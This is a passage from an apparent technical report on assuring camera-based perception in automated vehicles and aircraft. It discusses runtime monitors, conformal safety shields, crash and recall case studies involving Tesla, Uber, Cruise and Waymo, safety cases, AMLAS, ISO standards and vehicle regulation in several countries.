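Taxiing is an easier case because taxiways don't move and a monitor can check the aircraft's position against known limits. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a demonstration by Collins Aerospace based on the first edition of F3269. Several different monitors check the aircraft's position and the outputs of a network that uses a camera to track the centreline, as TaxiNet does. The monitors have to keep the aircraft on the taxiway without stopping it unnecessarily.

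According to the project's page on the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe when the team simulated a defect in the learned component. This test shows that the mechanism works for that defect, but not how often it would fail in service.

### Acting safely when the state is uncertain

Two other methods keep the camera and network and restrict what the vehicle does with the estimate. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) starts from a shield, a table of the actions allowed in each state. An action is allowed if the probability of failure within the next few steps can be kept below a limit λ. Conformal prediction then makes the network output a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The vehicle may take an action only if the table allows it in every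 state in the set.

If an aircraft could be either on the centreline, or to the left of it and pointing left, turning left is ruled out but turning right may still be allowed. If it could be at either edge of the taxiway and pointing outwards, there may be no action that is safe in both states, which Scarbro and colleagues call being stuck.

The tests used a simulated wheeled robot and 5,500 images of a taxiway. With the new shield, the robot was generally less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than with a shield that relies on a single estimate. With 95% sets, it could also complete more runs. The 99% and 99.5% sets were larger, and with them the robot was very likely to get stuck.

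The proved guarantee is weak. It applies only to a vehicle with perfect perception that never gets stuck, and it bounds the probability of failure over *n* steps by 1 − (1 − λ)^*n*. With the strictest limit in the experiments, λ = 0.1, the probability of failure over 30 steps could be as high as 96%. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work, because a shielded robot may visit different positions from those in the calibration images. Dixit and colleagues avoided this problem by calibrating on whole rooms.

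The other method, a correction by Miao and colleagues, acts on the most dangerous true state that an inverted perception contract allows for the current estimate. They learned this contract from three hours of simulated driving. On test data, the set of states it allowed contained the true one 91.2% of the time. In bad weather, with the same perception networks, the method kept the car safe in all 15 scenarios with one steering controller but in only 6 of 15 with another. The controllers may have taken the car through different positions, some of which the contract covered less well.

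The method assumes that an action that is safe in the most dangerous state is also safe in the others. That assumption is reasonable for the distance to the car ahead, as long as nobody is following too closely. The assumption fails if the car could be near either edge of its lane, because steering away from one edge brings it closer to the other. Scarbro's shield would stop the car from acting in that case, while this method would choose one edge and steer away from it.

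The method also handles complete misses poorly. If the contract allows for the network overlooking a car directly ahead, the possible states after "no car detected" always include a dangerous one, so the vehicle can never drive normally. If the contract doesn't allow for such a miss, the method can't correct it.

### Choosing a safe fallback

All these designs need a safe fallback for when the monitor intervenes. A car can stop in a car park, but a sudden stop on a motorway may cause a crash from behind. An aircraft can't stop in flight, and one that stops on a runway while taxiing may be in danger.

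F3269 allows several recovery functions, which designers should rank, for example by risk. A drone might return to its starting point or land immediately. In NASA drone flights that Ancel et al. (2024) describe, the runtime assurance system worked independently of the unassured autopilot, and either the system or a pilot could carry out the emergency action. A human driver is a less dependable fallback, because people become less alert when they watch an automated system for a long time.

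False alarms limit how cautious the monitor can be. Suppose one emergency stop in 1,000 on a motorway ends in a crash, and the developer accepts one such crash per 100 million kilometres. The monitor may then cause at most one unnecessary stop per 100,000 kilometres. At 100 km/h and 20 checks a second, that is one false alarm in 72 million checks.

Gentler braking makes each false alarm less dangerous, but the monitor has to act earlier. At a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, the car in the first example has to start braking at a measured distance of about 41 metres instead of 22. More harmless objects will be within that distance, so there will probably be more false alarms.

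### The study of road hazards

Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) calculated how much perception and the rest of the driving system each contribute to crashes in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*. In their model, a car moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at a junction, whether it is driving fast and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking. They used recordings of human drivers to estimate how often the car changes state. When a hazard appears, perception may briefly miss it. The driving policy, which in this study includes the safety monitors, may also fail to respond to a hazard that perception has detected.

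In one experiment, perception overlooked one hazard in 1,000, and the policy never failed when perception was on time. The probability of a serious crash in 9,100 hours of driving was about 0.1%. In another, perception was perfect and the policy failed at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour spent in hazards, which gave a probability of 1.2%. When both could fail, the results depended almost entirely on the policy's failure rate. With that rate at 10⁻⁶, raising the share of overlooked hazards from one in a million to one in 100,000 made almost no difference.

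This conclusion depends on what happens after the car misses a hazard. In the combined experiments, the car always detects it after a short delay and can't crash during the delay. After that, the policy fails at most 10⁻³ times per hour. If the rest of the hazard lasts two seconds, at most one late detection in 1.8 million leads to a crash.

If instead one late detection in 100 leads to a crash and perception initially misses one hazard in 10,000, perception causes one crash per million hazards. A policy with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour causes about one per 180 million, so perception would be the larger cause by a factor of 180. A network that never recognises a certain kind of vehicle also breaks the assumption that the car always detects the hazard eventually.

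Popov and colleagues call even miss rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000 "likely very optimistic" and conclude that perception has an important influence on safety. Their model considers only collisions between cars, so it doesn't estimate the risk to pedestrians. The study gives good reason to assure the policy and monitors carefully, but it doesn't justify less work on perception.

### Whether learned perception still needs assurance

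The strongest claim for runtime assurance is that it removes the need to assure the network, because if the monitor prevents every collision, the network's errors affect only comfort and delay. However, someone then has to assure the monitor. Collins Aerospace's slides from the taxiing project, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), raise the question of whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component.

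If the learned system would cause a collision once per 100,000 kilometres, and the monitor fails to prevent one in 1,000 of these collisions, the car has one dangerous failure per 100 million kilometres, which meets the running example's target. At 95% confidence, supporting the first rate takes 300,000 kilometres of driving in which the learned system would not have caused a collision, and supporting the second takes 3,000 successful interventions.

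As with the pedestrian conflicts, collecting these interventions would take 300 million kilometres of ordinary driving, so developers have to stage them. Staged results may be too optimistic if the conditions that cause the network's errors on the road also weaken the monitor's sensor.

Part of the monitor's evidence can come from proof, because the path of a lidar beam is much easier to model than a network's response to an image. An assessor can therefore check a short program and a list of physical conditions. For large, solid obstacles in clear air and at limited speeds, this reduces what the developer has to show about the network.

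A lidar monitor can't check everything the main network does, such as reading a traffic light or predicting that a child will run into the road. The developer can give the monitor a learned component for these tasks, which then needs assurance itself, or make the car slow down whenever the worst case is possible. If neither is acceptable, the safety claim still depends on evidence about the main network.

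## What crashes and recalls show about the assurance methods

In the taxiing demonstration, engineers chose which defect to simulate. Crashes and recalls reveal faults that developers overlooked or decided to accept. These faults fall into five kinds, and most cases combine several of them:

- **Missed object:** perception does not report something that is there.
- **Wrong interpretation:** perception reports the object but gets its type, movement or importance wrong.
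- **Poor tracking over time:** the system loses an object between images, or starts its record of the object again.
- **Unplanned condition:** the vehicle meets a situation that its design does not cover.
- **Faulty response:** the vehicle acts badly although perception has reported enough for it to act well.

### Tesla at Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S was travelling at 119 km/h on a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was steering and controlling the speed, and the driver was responsible for watching the road. An oncoming lorry turned left across the car's path. The car went under the trailer without braking, and the driver died.

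The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents but does not regulate vehicles. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), nothing in the car's data indicates that the system identified the lorry as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car had a camera and a radar, but the only images investigators recovered came from an unrelated earlier event, so they could not check what the camera had recorded.

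Tesla had designed the automatic braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane. If the camera detected an object but could not classify it as a vehicle, the car braked only if the radar detected it too. A miss by either sensor was therefore enough to prevent braking for such objects.

After the crash, NHTSA tested a Model S and a Mercedes C300 on a track. The Tesla avoided a collision in most rear-end scenarios, but neither car responded effectively to a vehicle crossing its path. None of the companies NHTSA asked had designed automatic braking for crossing traffic in cars up to model year 2016, and the agency found no defect. A project that NHTSA sponsored from 2007 had validated radar and camera systems for rear-end collisions, but it could not validate its tests for crossing vehicles.

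Crossing traffic was also outside the conditions Tesla intended. The owner's manual reserved automatic steering for highways with entry and exit ramps, but the software let the driver use it on a road with ordinary junctions. During 37 minutes on Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's overreliance on automation. It found that Tesla's design had contributed to that overreliance, and argued that manufacturers should make such systems work only inside their ODD.

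Tesla's update after the crash made the car warn drivers sooner when they took their hands off the wheel. On 1 March 2019, a Model 3 on Autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida. The Associated Press called the crash "strikingly similar" to the earlier one. The car was travelling at 111 km/h and the lorry at about 18 km/h. The driver, who died, had switched Autopilot on about 10 seconds earlier, and neither he nor the car took evasive action (Claims Journal, 2019). The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* attributes the crash partly to Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and to NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking such limits.

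The 2016 results gave an assessor a clear reason to repeat the crossing test on the Model 3 before accepting any claim about roads with junctions, although they did not prove that this newer car would fail.

### Uber at Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own cameras, lidar, radar and driving software, and a test driver sat behind the wheel. It was travelling at about 71 km/h on a dry road lit by street lamps.

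Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 107 metres away. At that speed, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs only about 38 metres to stop. The software spent most of the available time relabelling her, as the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out:

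| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
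| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the software relabelled the woman, it discarded her past positions, so it could not work out that she was walking across the road and usually treated her as stationary. When it labelled her a vehicle or bicycle for long enough, it predicted that she would follow her lane. It could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only for something it kept labelling as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

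The label "unknown object" worked much like an alarm from an OOD detector, but the software then assumed that the object would stay where it was. Such a detector improves safety only if the car responds cautiously to the alarm.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Avoiding the collision would have required a deceleration of about 8 metres per second squared, but Uber had limited automatic braking to 7. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause in such emergencies, because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, and it relied on the test driver to step in. After the pause, the software was set to brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer do that, so with 0.2 seconds left the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. The driver had been looking down towards her phone,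 which was streaming a television show, until about a second before the impact. The car hit the woman at 63 km/h. Braking at the permitted 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have cut this to roughly 30 km/h, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

The Volvo's own automatic braking could have acted as an independent monitor, but Uber switched it off whenever its software was driving. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. In the 17, slowing the car gave her enough time to walk clear.

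In Guajardo and colleagues' simulation of this crash, a certificate monitor signalled for emergency braking. The monitor uses an object's label only to tell the road surface from everything else, so a switch from "vehicle" to "bicycle" would not have affected it. However, the main system in the simulation had already identified the bicycle correctly. The simulation therefore confirms that the distance check works, but not that the monitor would have signalled for braking despite the classification errors in Uber's software.

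Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, but this had not been enough to reveal the danger. Even if none of those trips had involved a fatal crash and the software had stayed the same throughout, they would show with 95% confidence only that the fatal crash rate was at most about one per 17,000 trips.

A test with someone pushing a bicycle across a closed road at night would have been far more informative. Uber's test drivers told the NTSB that they routinely came across pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, so the company probably had recordings of them. Engineers could have replayed the recordings and counted how often a person's label changed. A perception contract that limited the error in an object's estimated speed would also have drawn attention to the problem, because the system treated a walking person as stationary each time the label changed.

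Engineers could have found the rest of the fault without running the network, since the one-second pause was a design rule. An attempt to prove that the car brakes as hard as it can once a collision is imminent would have failed, even assuming perfect detection. A weaker requirement, that the car avoids every avoidable collision, might not have exposed Uber's decision not to brake hard just to soften an impact. Formal methods can deal with this part of the case well, but only if somebody writes down the right requirement.

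After the crash, Uber made the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and removed the pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That result covers one known crash, so it is weak evidence of how the new version would handle other pedestrians.

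### Cruise in San Francisco

At about 9.30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in a San Francisco crosswalk and threw her in front of an unoccupied Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the timelines from both. The robotaxi had tracked the pedestrian for about 36 seconds before it lost her. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only whether either of them would obstruct the robotaxi. Two seconds before the robotaxi hit her, the tracking broke down, and the software then recognised her only intermittently.

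She landed in the robotaxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the impact, about 6.5 metres ahead. Exponent calculated that a brake command at that moment would have been just in time to avoid her. The command came half a second later, in response to an unidentified obstacle, and the car hit her at 30 km/h. Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her as well.

The car's next action has no such excuse. The software tracked the pedestrian's position inaccurately, partly because the car's own body hid her from the lidar, and it classified the collision as a side impact. The car was designed to respond to a side impact by pulling over to the outermost lane instead of making an emergency stop. It was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so about a twentieth of a second after stopping it set off again, reaching 12 km/h with the woman underneath.

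A camera on the car's left side showed her legs the whole time, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car eventually stopped because her body made a wheel slip, which triggered a check on the car's movement. Without that check, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres.

Exponent found no hardware or software component that failed to work as designed. Koopman therefore calls for more attention to "functional insufficiencies", the hazards that ISO 21448 covers. He also argues that the car should have needed approval from Cruise's remote staff before moving again. The staff connected only when the car was already pulling over.

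A rule that the car stays put after any collision until a person has checked would not depend on perception to locate the victim, and engineers could verify it in ordinary code. But a stopped robotaxi can block a road, and San Francisco had already objected to Cruise's cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews.

According to Cruise, this was the first pedestrian injury involving its cars in over five million miles (8 million kilometres). That distance without an injury would have supported an upper bound of about one pedestrian injury per 2.7 million kilometres, but it would have provided no evidence about how the car behaves with a person underneath it. Only a simulation or a staged test with a dummy in that position could have produced that evidence.

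### Recalls over a pole and closed freeways

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car that was pulling over in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. The perception system detected the pole, but according to Waymo's recall notice, the software gave it a low "damage score", a rating of how much harm hitting an object would do, and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the driving surface. Waymo changed the software and the maps in its fleet of 672 cars. Tests with poles standing directly on the road surface could have exposed the fault, and a lidar monitor that treats every upright object as an obstacle would not have needed a damage score.

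In November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The department reported that three cars had driven into closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, according to The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. Another car had tried to get past a highway patrol vehicle that was holding back traffic.

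Days later Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. It was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes. Waymo knew of no collisions or injuries from that problem, so its low rate of injury crashes did not reveal it. An assessor can list lane closures in an ODD table and reproduce them on a test track only after identifying them as a case to test.

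Poor visibility is easier to foresee. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a camera-based driver-assistance system, after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian. The agency wanted to know whether the system could detect when visibility was too poor for its cameras and respond appropriately. That requires the system to notice when it has left its operational design domain (ODD). The robotaxi company Zoox issued a recall in July 2026 because of smoke.

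### Whether a fix worked

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that is picking up or dropping off children. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo finished installing a software update on 17 November 2025 and recalled 3,067 cars the following month.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal check on whether a remedy works. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that it covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the known incidents happened after the update. Wilson's (2026) *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* reports that the Austin school district counted 19 of these. In at least one case a remote worker in Michigan had misidentified the bus, so a better network might not have prevented the violation. Waymo says it has received no citations for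 passing school buses since March 2026.

We can't calculate a failure rate from the 19 violations or the absence of citations without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Waymo's fleet has grown, so the cars could commit more violations even if each car had become safer. If the requirement is that a car passes fewer than one stopped bus in 1,000, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 encounters without a violation, or about 28,000 if there are 19. The developer therefore needs to test a fix for a rare failure separately, with staged buses or replayed recordings, before saying that it worked.

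Waymo argues that the recall process does not suit software that improves continuously. According to Wilson, NHTSA maintains that a remedy must demonstrably remove the risk.

### The cases against the methods

The table gives a judgement, made in hindsight, on whether each method could have exposed the fault or limited the harm:

| Case | Kind of failure | Pixel-norm certificate | Proof over a model | Targeted test | Independent monitor |
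|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, Williston and Delray Beach | Missed object, unplanned condition | No | Only if the model included crossing traffic | Yes, as NHTSA's track tests showed | Only if engineers designed it for crossing traffic |
| Uber, Tempe | Wrong interpretation, poor tracking, faulty response | At most a hint | Yes, for the braking rules | Yes | Yes, in Volvo's simulation |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Poor tracking, wrong interpretation, faulty response | No | Only if the model included a person under the car | Yes | Partly: the wheel-slip check shortened the dragging |
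| Waymo, utility pole | Wrong interpretation, plus a gap in the map | No | Only if every solid object counted as an obstacle | Yes | Yes, on the same condition |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Unplanned condition | No | Only if the model included closures | Yes | No, if it only prevents collisions |
| Waymo, school buses | In one case, a human error | No | Unlikely | Yes | No, if it only prevents collisions |

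Pixel-norm certificates do badly because none of these failures came from a tiny change to an image. A certificate for the Phoenix pole could have guaranteed that the wrong damage score stayed the same under tiny pixel changes. In Tempe, the changing labels suggest that the classifier was close to a class boundary, so certificates on similar recordings might have been small or missing. Counting the label changes in those recordings would have been easier and would have measured the problem directly.

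Proofs do better on faulty responses than on missed objects because the rules for responses are explicit. They also depend on somebody including the relevant situation in the model. Targeted tests likewise depend on somebody thinking of the situation, which the column of "yes" answers does not show. Uber and Tesla knew about jaywalkers and crossing traffic, so an assessor could have demanded tests for them. The Cruise crash was much harder to foresee. Koopman reports that Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such an impact as an "insane hypothetical".

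Extra sensors would not have helped in the Tempe or San Francisco cases. Both cars had cameras, lidar and radar, and their sensors detected the pedestrian each time, but the software that labelled and tracked her lost the information.

A larger sample also suggests that perception is only part of the problem. Guajardo and colleagues cite a study of nearly 160,000 disengagements, in which an automated test car handed control to its driver or the driver took over. Perception errors directly caused 21% of them, mostly through faulty object detection. Perception may have contributed to another 53%, and the remaining quarter had other causes.

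### Limits of the record

Half a dozen cases cannot show how common each kind of failure is. They became known because somebody died or a regulator intervened, and a network's failure to detect an object seldom leads to an investigation when it has no consequences.

The companies also control much of the evidence. The NTSB needed Tesla's software to read the Williston car's data. Volvo and Uber ran the simulations that showed how the Tempe crash could have gone differently. Cruise commissioned the reports on its own crash, and the published version of Exponent's analysis is heavily redacted.

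Early accounts can also leave out the most important failure. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise's managers were focused on correcting press reports that blamed the robotaxi for the original collision. In meetings with regulators that day, they played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. The video for journalists ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian. An assessor who relied on the first account would have recorded a crash caused by a human driver, with no fault in the robotaxi. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks after the crash.

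Counting only the probable causes in official findings can miss perception failures. The NTSB gives the test driver's distraction as the probable cause of the Tempe crash and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor, but the software also never identified the victim as a pedestrian.

When a monitor brakes in time or a test driver takes over, there is usually no crash to investigate, so crash reports make every assurance method look worse than it is. They can also obscure the harm from false alarms. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. As with Waymo's rear-end crashes, it is impossible to tell from the count whether any of the test cars had braked for nothing.

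Developers' own logs could fill part of this gap. Engineers can simulate what the car would have done without each intervention. They can then estimate how many collisions the monitor or driver prevented and how many interventions were unnecessary.

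## What standards and regulators accept as evidence

To get an outsider to accept their evidence, developers have to combine proofs, tests and analyses into one argument. This is usually a safety case, which uses evidence to argue that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for the smallest ones. A careful developer also lists defeaters, which are possibilities that would make a claim fail if true.

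### A safety case for pedestrian detection

Some published safety cases contain claims that nobody could check. *The missing link* cites a framework from Aurora, a developer of driverless lorries, whose most detailed claims include that the engineering process is "appropriate for safety critical design". Others give numbers but don't connect them. One template sets a limit of 89 crashes per million miles for the vehicle and claims that its detector finds traffic lights in 87% of the images that contain them, with no explanation of how the detection rate affects the crash rate.

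As a remedy, the computer scientist John Rushby suggested that every step inside the argument should be a deduction and only the claims at the bottom should generalise from samples. *The missing link* adopts this approach.

In the running example, the main claim is that the car has at most one dangerous miss per 100 million one-kilometre segments inside its ODD. Suppose the developer allots half of this allowance to missed pedestrians, 30% to missed stopped vehicles and 20% to everything else. If the car stays within all three shares, the main claim follows by addition.

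The pedestrian share is one dangerous miss per 200 million kilometres. If the car has at most one pedestrian conflict per 1,000 kilometres, it can have a dangerous miss in at most one conflict in 200,000. This part of the safety case could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car has at most one pedestrian conflict per 1,000 km | 900 conflicts in a million kilometres of logged driving | The operator adds a district with more pedestrians |
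| At up to 50 km/h, the car stops in time if perception reports the pedestrian at a measured distance of 22 metres or more | Proof from the braking formula, plus brake tests | A wet road, worn tyres or a distance error above 1 metre |
| Perception reports her later than that in at most one conflict in 200,000 | 600,000 recorded conflicts replayed to the network, with no late report | The developer has retrained the network, or the collection lacks pedestrians whom the old network overlooked |

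The proof in the middle row lets testers count late reports instead of collisions, but it does not show how often late reports happen. A separate claim must cover pedestrians who first come into view closer than 22 metres, for example that the car slows down beside parked vans.

If the two measured claims have to share a total risk of error of 5%, the replay needs about 740,000 conflicts instead of 600,000.

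The hardest claim to support covers everything other than pedestrians and stopped vehicles. Its share of the allowed dangerous misses is one per 500 million kilometres. There is no list of such situations to stage or replay, so ordinary driving alone would have to cover 1.5 billion kilometres without a dangerous miss. A developer could enlarge this share, but the car would then have to miss fewer pedestrians and stopped vehicles.

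The argument also assumes that the rest of the car is adequately designed and works as designed. Uber's test car did not meet this assumption, because its software waited a second before braking. An assessor therefore has to check the assumptions as carefully as the test results.

### York's method for learned components

The most widely used guide to writing the machine-learning part of a safety case is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), which Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages:

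1. Describe the system, its surroundings and what the learned component contributes to safety.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the component, such as a maximum position error.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and record the choices made.
5. Verify the model against the requirements, on data that the training team has not used.
6. Integrate the model into the vehicle and test it there.

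Each stage produces documents and an argument that they are good enough. In the pedestrian example, the third-stage argument would have to show that the recorded conflicts include enough people in dark clothing at night.

York's guidance accepts two kinds of evidence for the fifth stage. Khlaaf and Ryan say developers can test the model or analyse it without running it, including by formal proof. But they doubt that proof can establish much about perception, which lacks a complete specification.

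AMLAS specifies which arguments a developer should make but not how much evidence is enough. *The missing link* made a related criticism of an earlier pattern by Picardi and colleagues, some of whom later worked on AMLAS. It found that the pattern derives the component's requirements from the vehicle's without showing how.

### Standards for cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a car's electronics or software malfunction, such as a broken camera, a failing chip or a bug in the code that runs the network. It does not mainly address a network that runs as its developers intended and still misses a cyclist. The standard grades safety requirements from A to D. For D, the most demanding, it sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour. At 40 km/h, the running example allows dangerous misses at 40 times that rate.

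ISO 26262 recommends formal verification of software units at levels C and D but does not require it. Conventional analysis tools can find serious faults in the code around a network. Khlaaf and Ryan ran one on the source code of YOLO, a widely used object detector, and found unchecked memory operations that could make the program load wrong but plausible weights. They also found a possible conflict in a demonstration program that could corrupt camera images while the detector was using them.

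ISO 21448 covers cases such as a network missing a cyclist without malfunctioning. As Betschinske and colleagues describe the process, developers identify hazardous behaviour, set a criterion for acceptable risk, and search for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They then test known dangerous scenarios and look for unknown ones, with methods such as long-term fleet testing. After release, they have to monitor whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right. The search for hazards also has to cover conditions outside the ODD.

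The standard sets no numerical limit, but it lists several principles from which a developer can derive one. Under one principle, the car has to prevent more harm than it causes. Under another, it has to be at least as safe as a comparable existing system. A third requires the developer to reduce risk as far as is reasonably possible. These principles can produce different limits for the same car, so an assessor has to examine the choice of principle before the test distance. Each hazardous behaviour also needs its own limit, so missing a pedestrian and braking when nothing is there require separate calculations.

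ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance specific to artificial intelligence. It requires developers to derive safety requirements for the learned component, manage its data throughout its life and write an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It sets no maximum miss rate and does not require formal proof.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case. The developer may choose the methods but must address a long list of topics, including sensors, machine learning and the operational design domain, and have the case independently assessed. After release, the developer must measure whether the case's claims still hold. The standard specifies no test distance or failure rate. A proof can count as evidence if the developer justifies its assumptions.

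### How much test driving level 3 needs

ISO/TS 5083 (2025) covers the design and testing of automated driving systems as a whole. According to a draft quoted by Betschinske and colleagues, it "seems appropriate" to test level 3 systems on the road about as much as current level 2 systems. Drivers have to watch a level 2 system all the time, but can do something else while a level 3 system drives in stated conditions, as long as they are ready to take over on request.

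Perception needs more test driving at level 3 than at level 2, because a level 2 driver catches many of the system's errors. Suppose perception has a dangerous miss once per million kilometres and the driver prevents harm in 99 cases out of 100. The car then causes harm from this source once per 100 million kilometres, and supporting the perception rate takes 3 million kilometres without a dangerous miss. At level 3, where nobody is watching, perception has to reach one miss per 100 million kilometres by itself, which takes 300 million kilometres to support. A developer who drives only 3 million has covered 1% of that distance.

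The remark may simply reflect what is practical. Betschinske and colleagues note that the test distance for higher levels of automation becomes infeasible if developers calculate it in the same way as for level 2. The missing factor of 100 then has to come from other evidence, such as replayed recordings or sensors that fail independently. Developers have to name that evidence in the safety case, because nobody can tell from the test distance that it is missing.

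### What vehicle law requires

In the European Union, manufacturers need approval before they sell a type of vehicle, and Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated ones. Authorities examine the manufacturer's safety documentation and safety management, witness tests on tracks and roads, and require the manufacturer to report on vehicles in service. The manufacturer sets the criterion for acceptable risk. A footnote in the regulation gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative value, though manufacturers may use other measures.

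By the distance formula, supporting that rate at 95% confidence would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, or about 34 years for 100 cars driving day and night. A manufacturer therefore can't demonstrate the rate by road testing before release, though it is useful for setting targets.

Many countries outside the United States base their approvals on United Nations regulations. UN Regulation 157 covers level 3 systems on motorways and has allowed speeds of up to 130 km/h since 2023. In January 2026, a UN working party completed a draft regulation on automated driving systems in general, and the forum that adopts such rules was due to vote on it in June. The draft would require manufacturers to present a safety case, submit to an audit of their safety management, pass tests and monitor the cars in service.

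Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles designed to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. That standard is stricter than the average for all drivers, which includes drunk and distracted ones. The Act sets no failure rate. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

The United States does not require approval of vehicles before sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which set no maximum rate at which a driverless car may miss pedestrians. NHTSA collects crash reports and can order recalls, so it acts mainly on failures that have already happened. States can add their own conditions, as California does with its permits for driverless cars.

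China approves individual models for limited conditions. In December 2025 its industry ministry approved two level 3 cars, one for traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and one for up to 80 km/h on designated roads in Beijing. These limits reduce the harm a new system can do, but the approvals don't establish a failure rate.

None of these systems requires a formal proof of the perception network. An authority can consider one as part of the documentation, but would have to judge the scene model or perception contract that the proof relies on.

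### Learning assurance in European aviation

Aviation authorities approve aircraft before they enter service and grade each function by the harm its failure could cause. The levels run from A, for failures that could be catastrophic, through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor), to E, for failures that do not affect safety. For conventional software, more severe levels require more checks that every line of code follows from a requirement. These checks do not work for a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of the program the tests have exercised. A single image exercises nearly every neuron, so one test can give 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

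EASA therefore asks for learning assurance, which means evidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process itself. Its 2024 concept paper sets objectives for each stage, from the data to the finished system. For a camera network, these are some of the most important:

- The developer has to state, with numbers, how much worse the network could perform on new data than on its training data, and check this on the test data.
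- The results on the test data feed into the safety assessment of the whole aircraft.
- The network has to remain stable under expected disturbances, such as sensor noise, throughout its ODD.
- Tests have to include rare and difficult conditions such as snow and fog, inputs outside the ODD, and deliberately misleading inputs.

EASA also warns that changing the network after a poor test result may invalidate the test data, so that the developer needs a new independent set. A team that keeps adjusting a network until it passes the same test has partly trained it on that test. The requirement for a numerical limit on the network's error on new data is harder to meet. EASA's own research project, MLEAP, found such limits inconclusive for deep networks.

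Bezzecchi and colleagues at Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace report that EASA will at first accept machine learning only in functions below assurance levels A and B, and only if the network is trained on labelled examples before installation. Including a learned component in a larger system does not in itself lower the level of assurance the component needs, so a developer who relies on a runtime monitor to reduce the network's importance has to justify that reduction.

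### Where EASA expects formal proof

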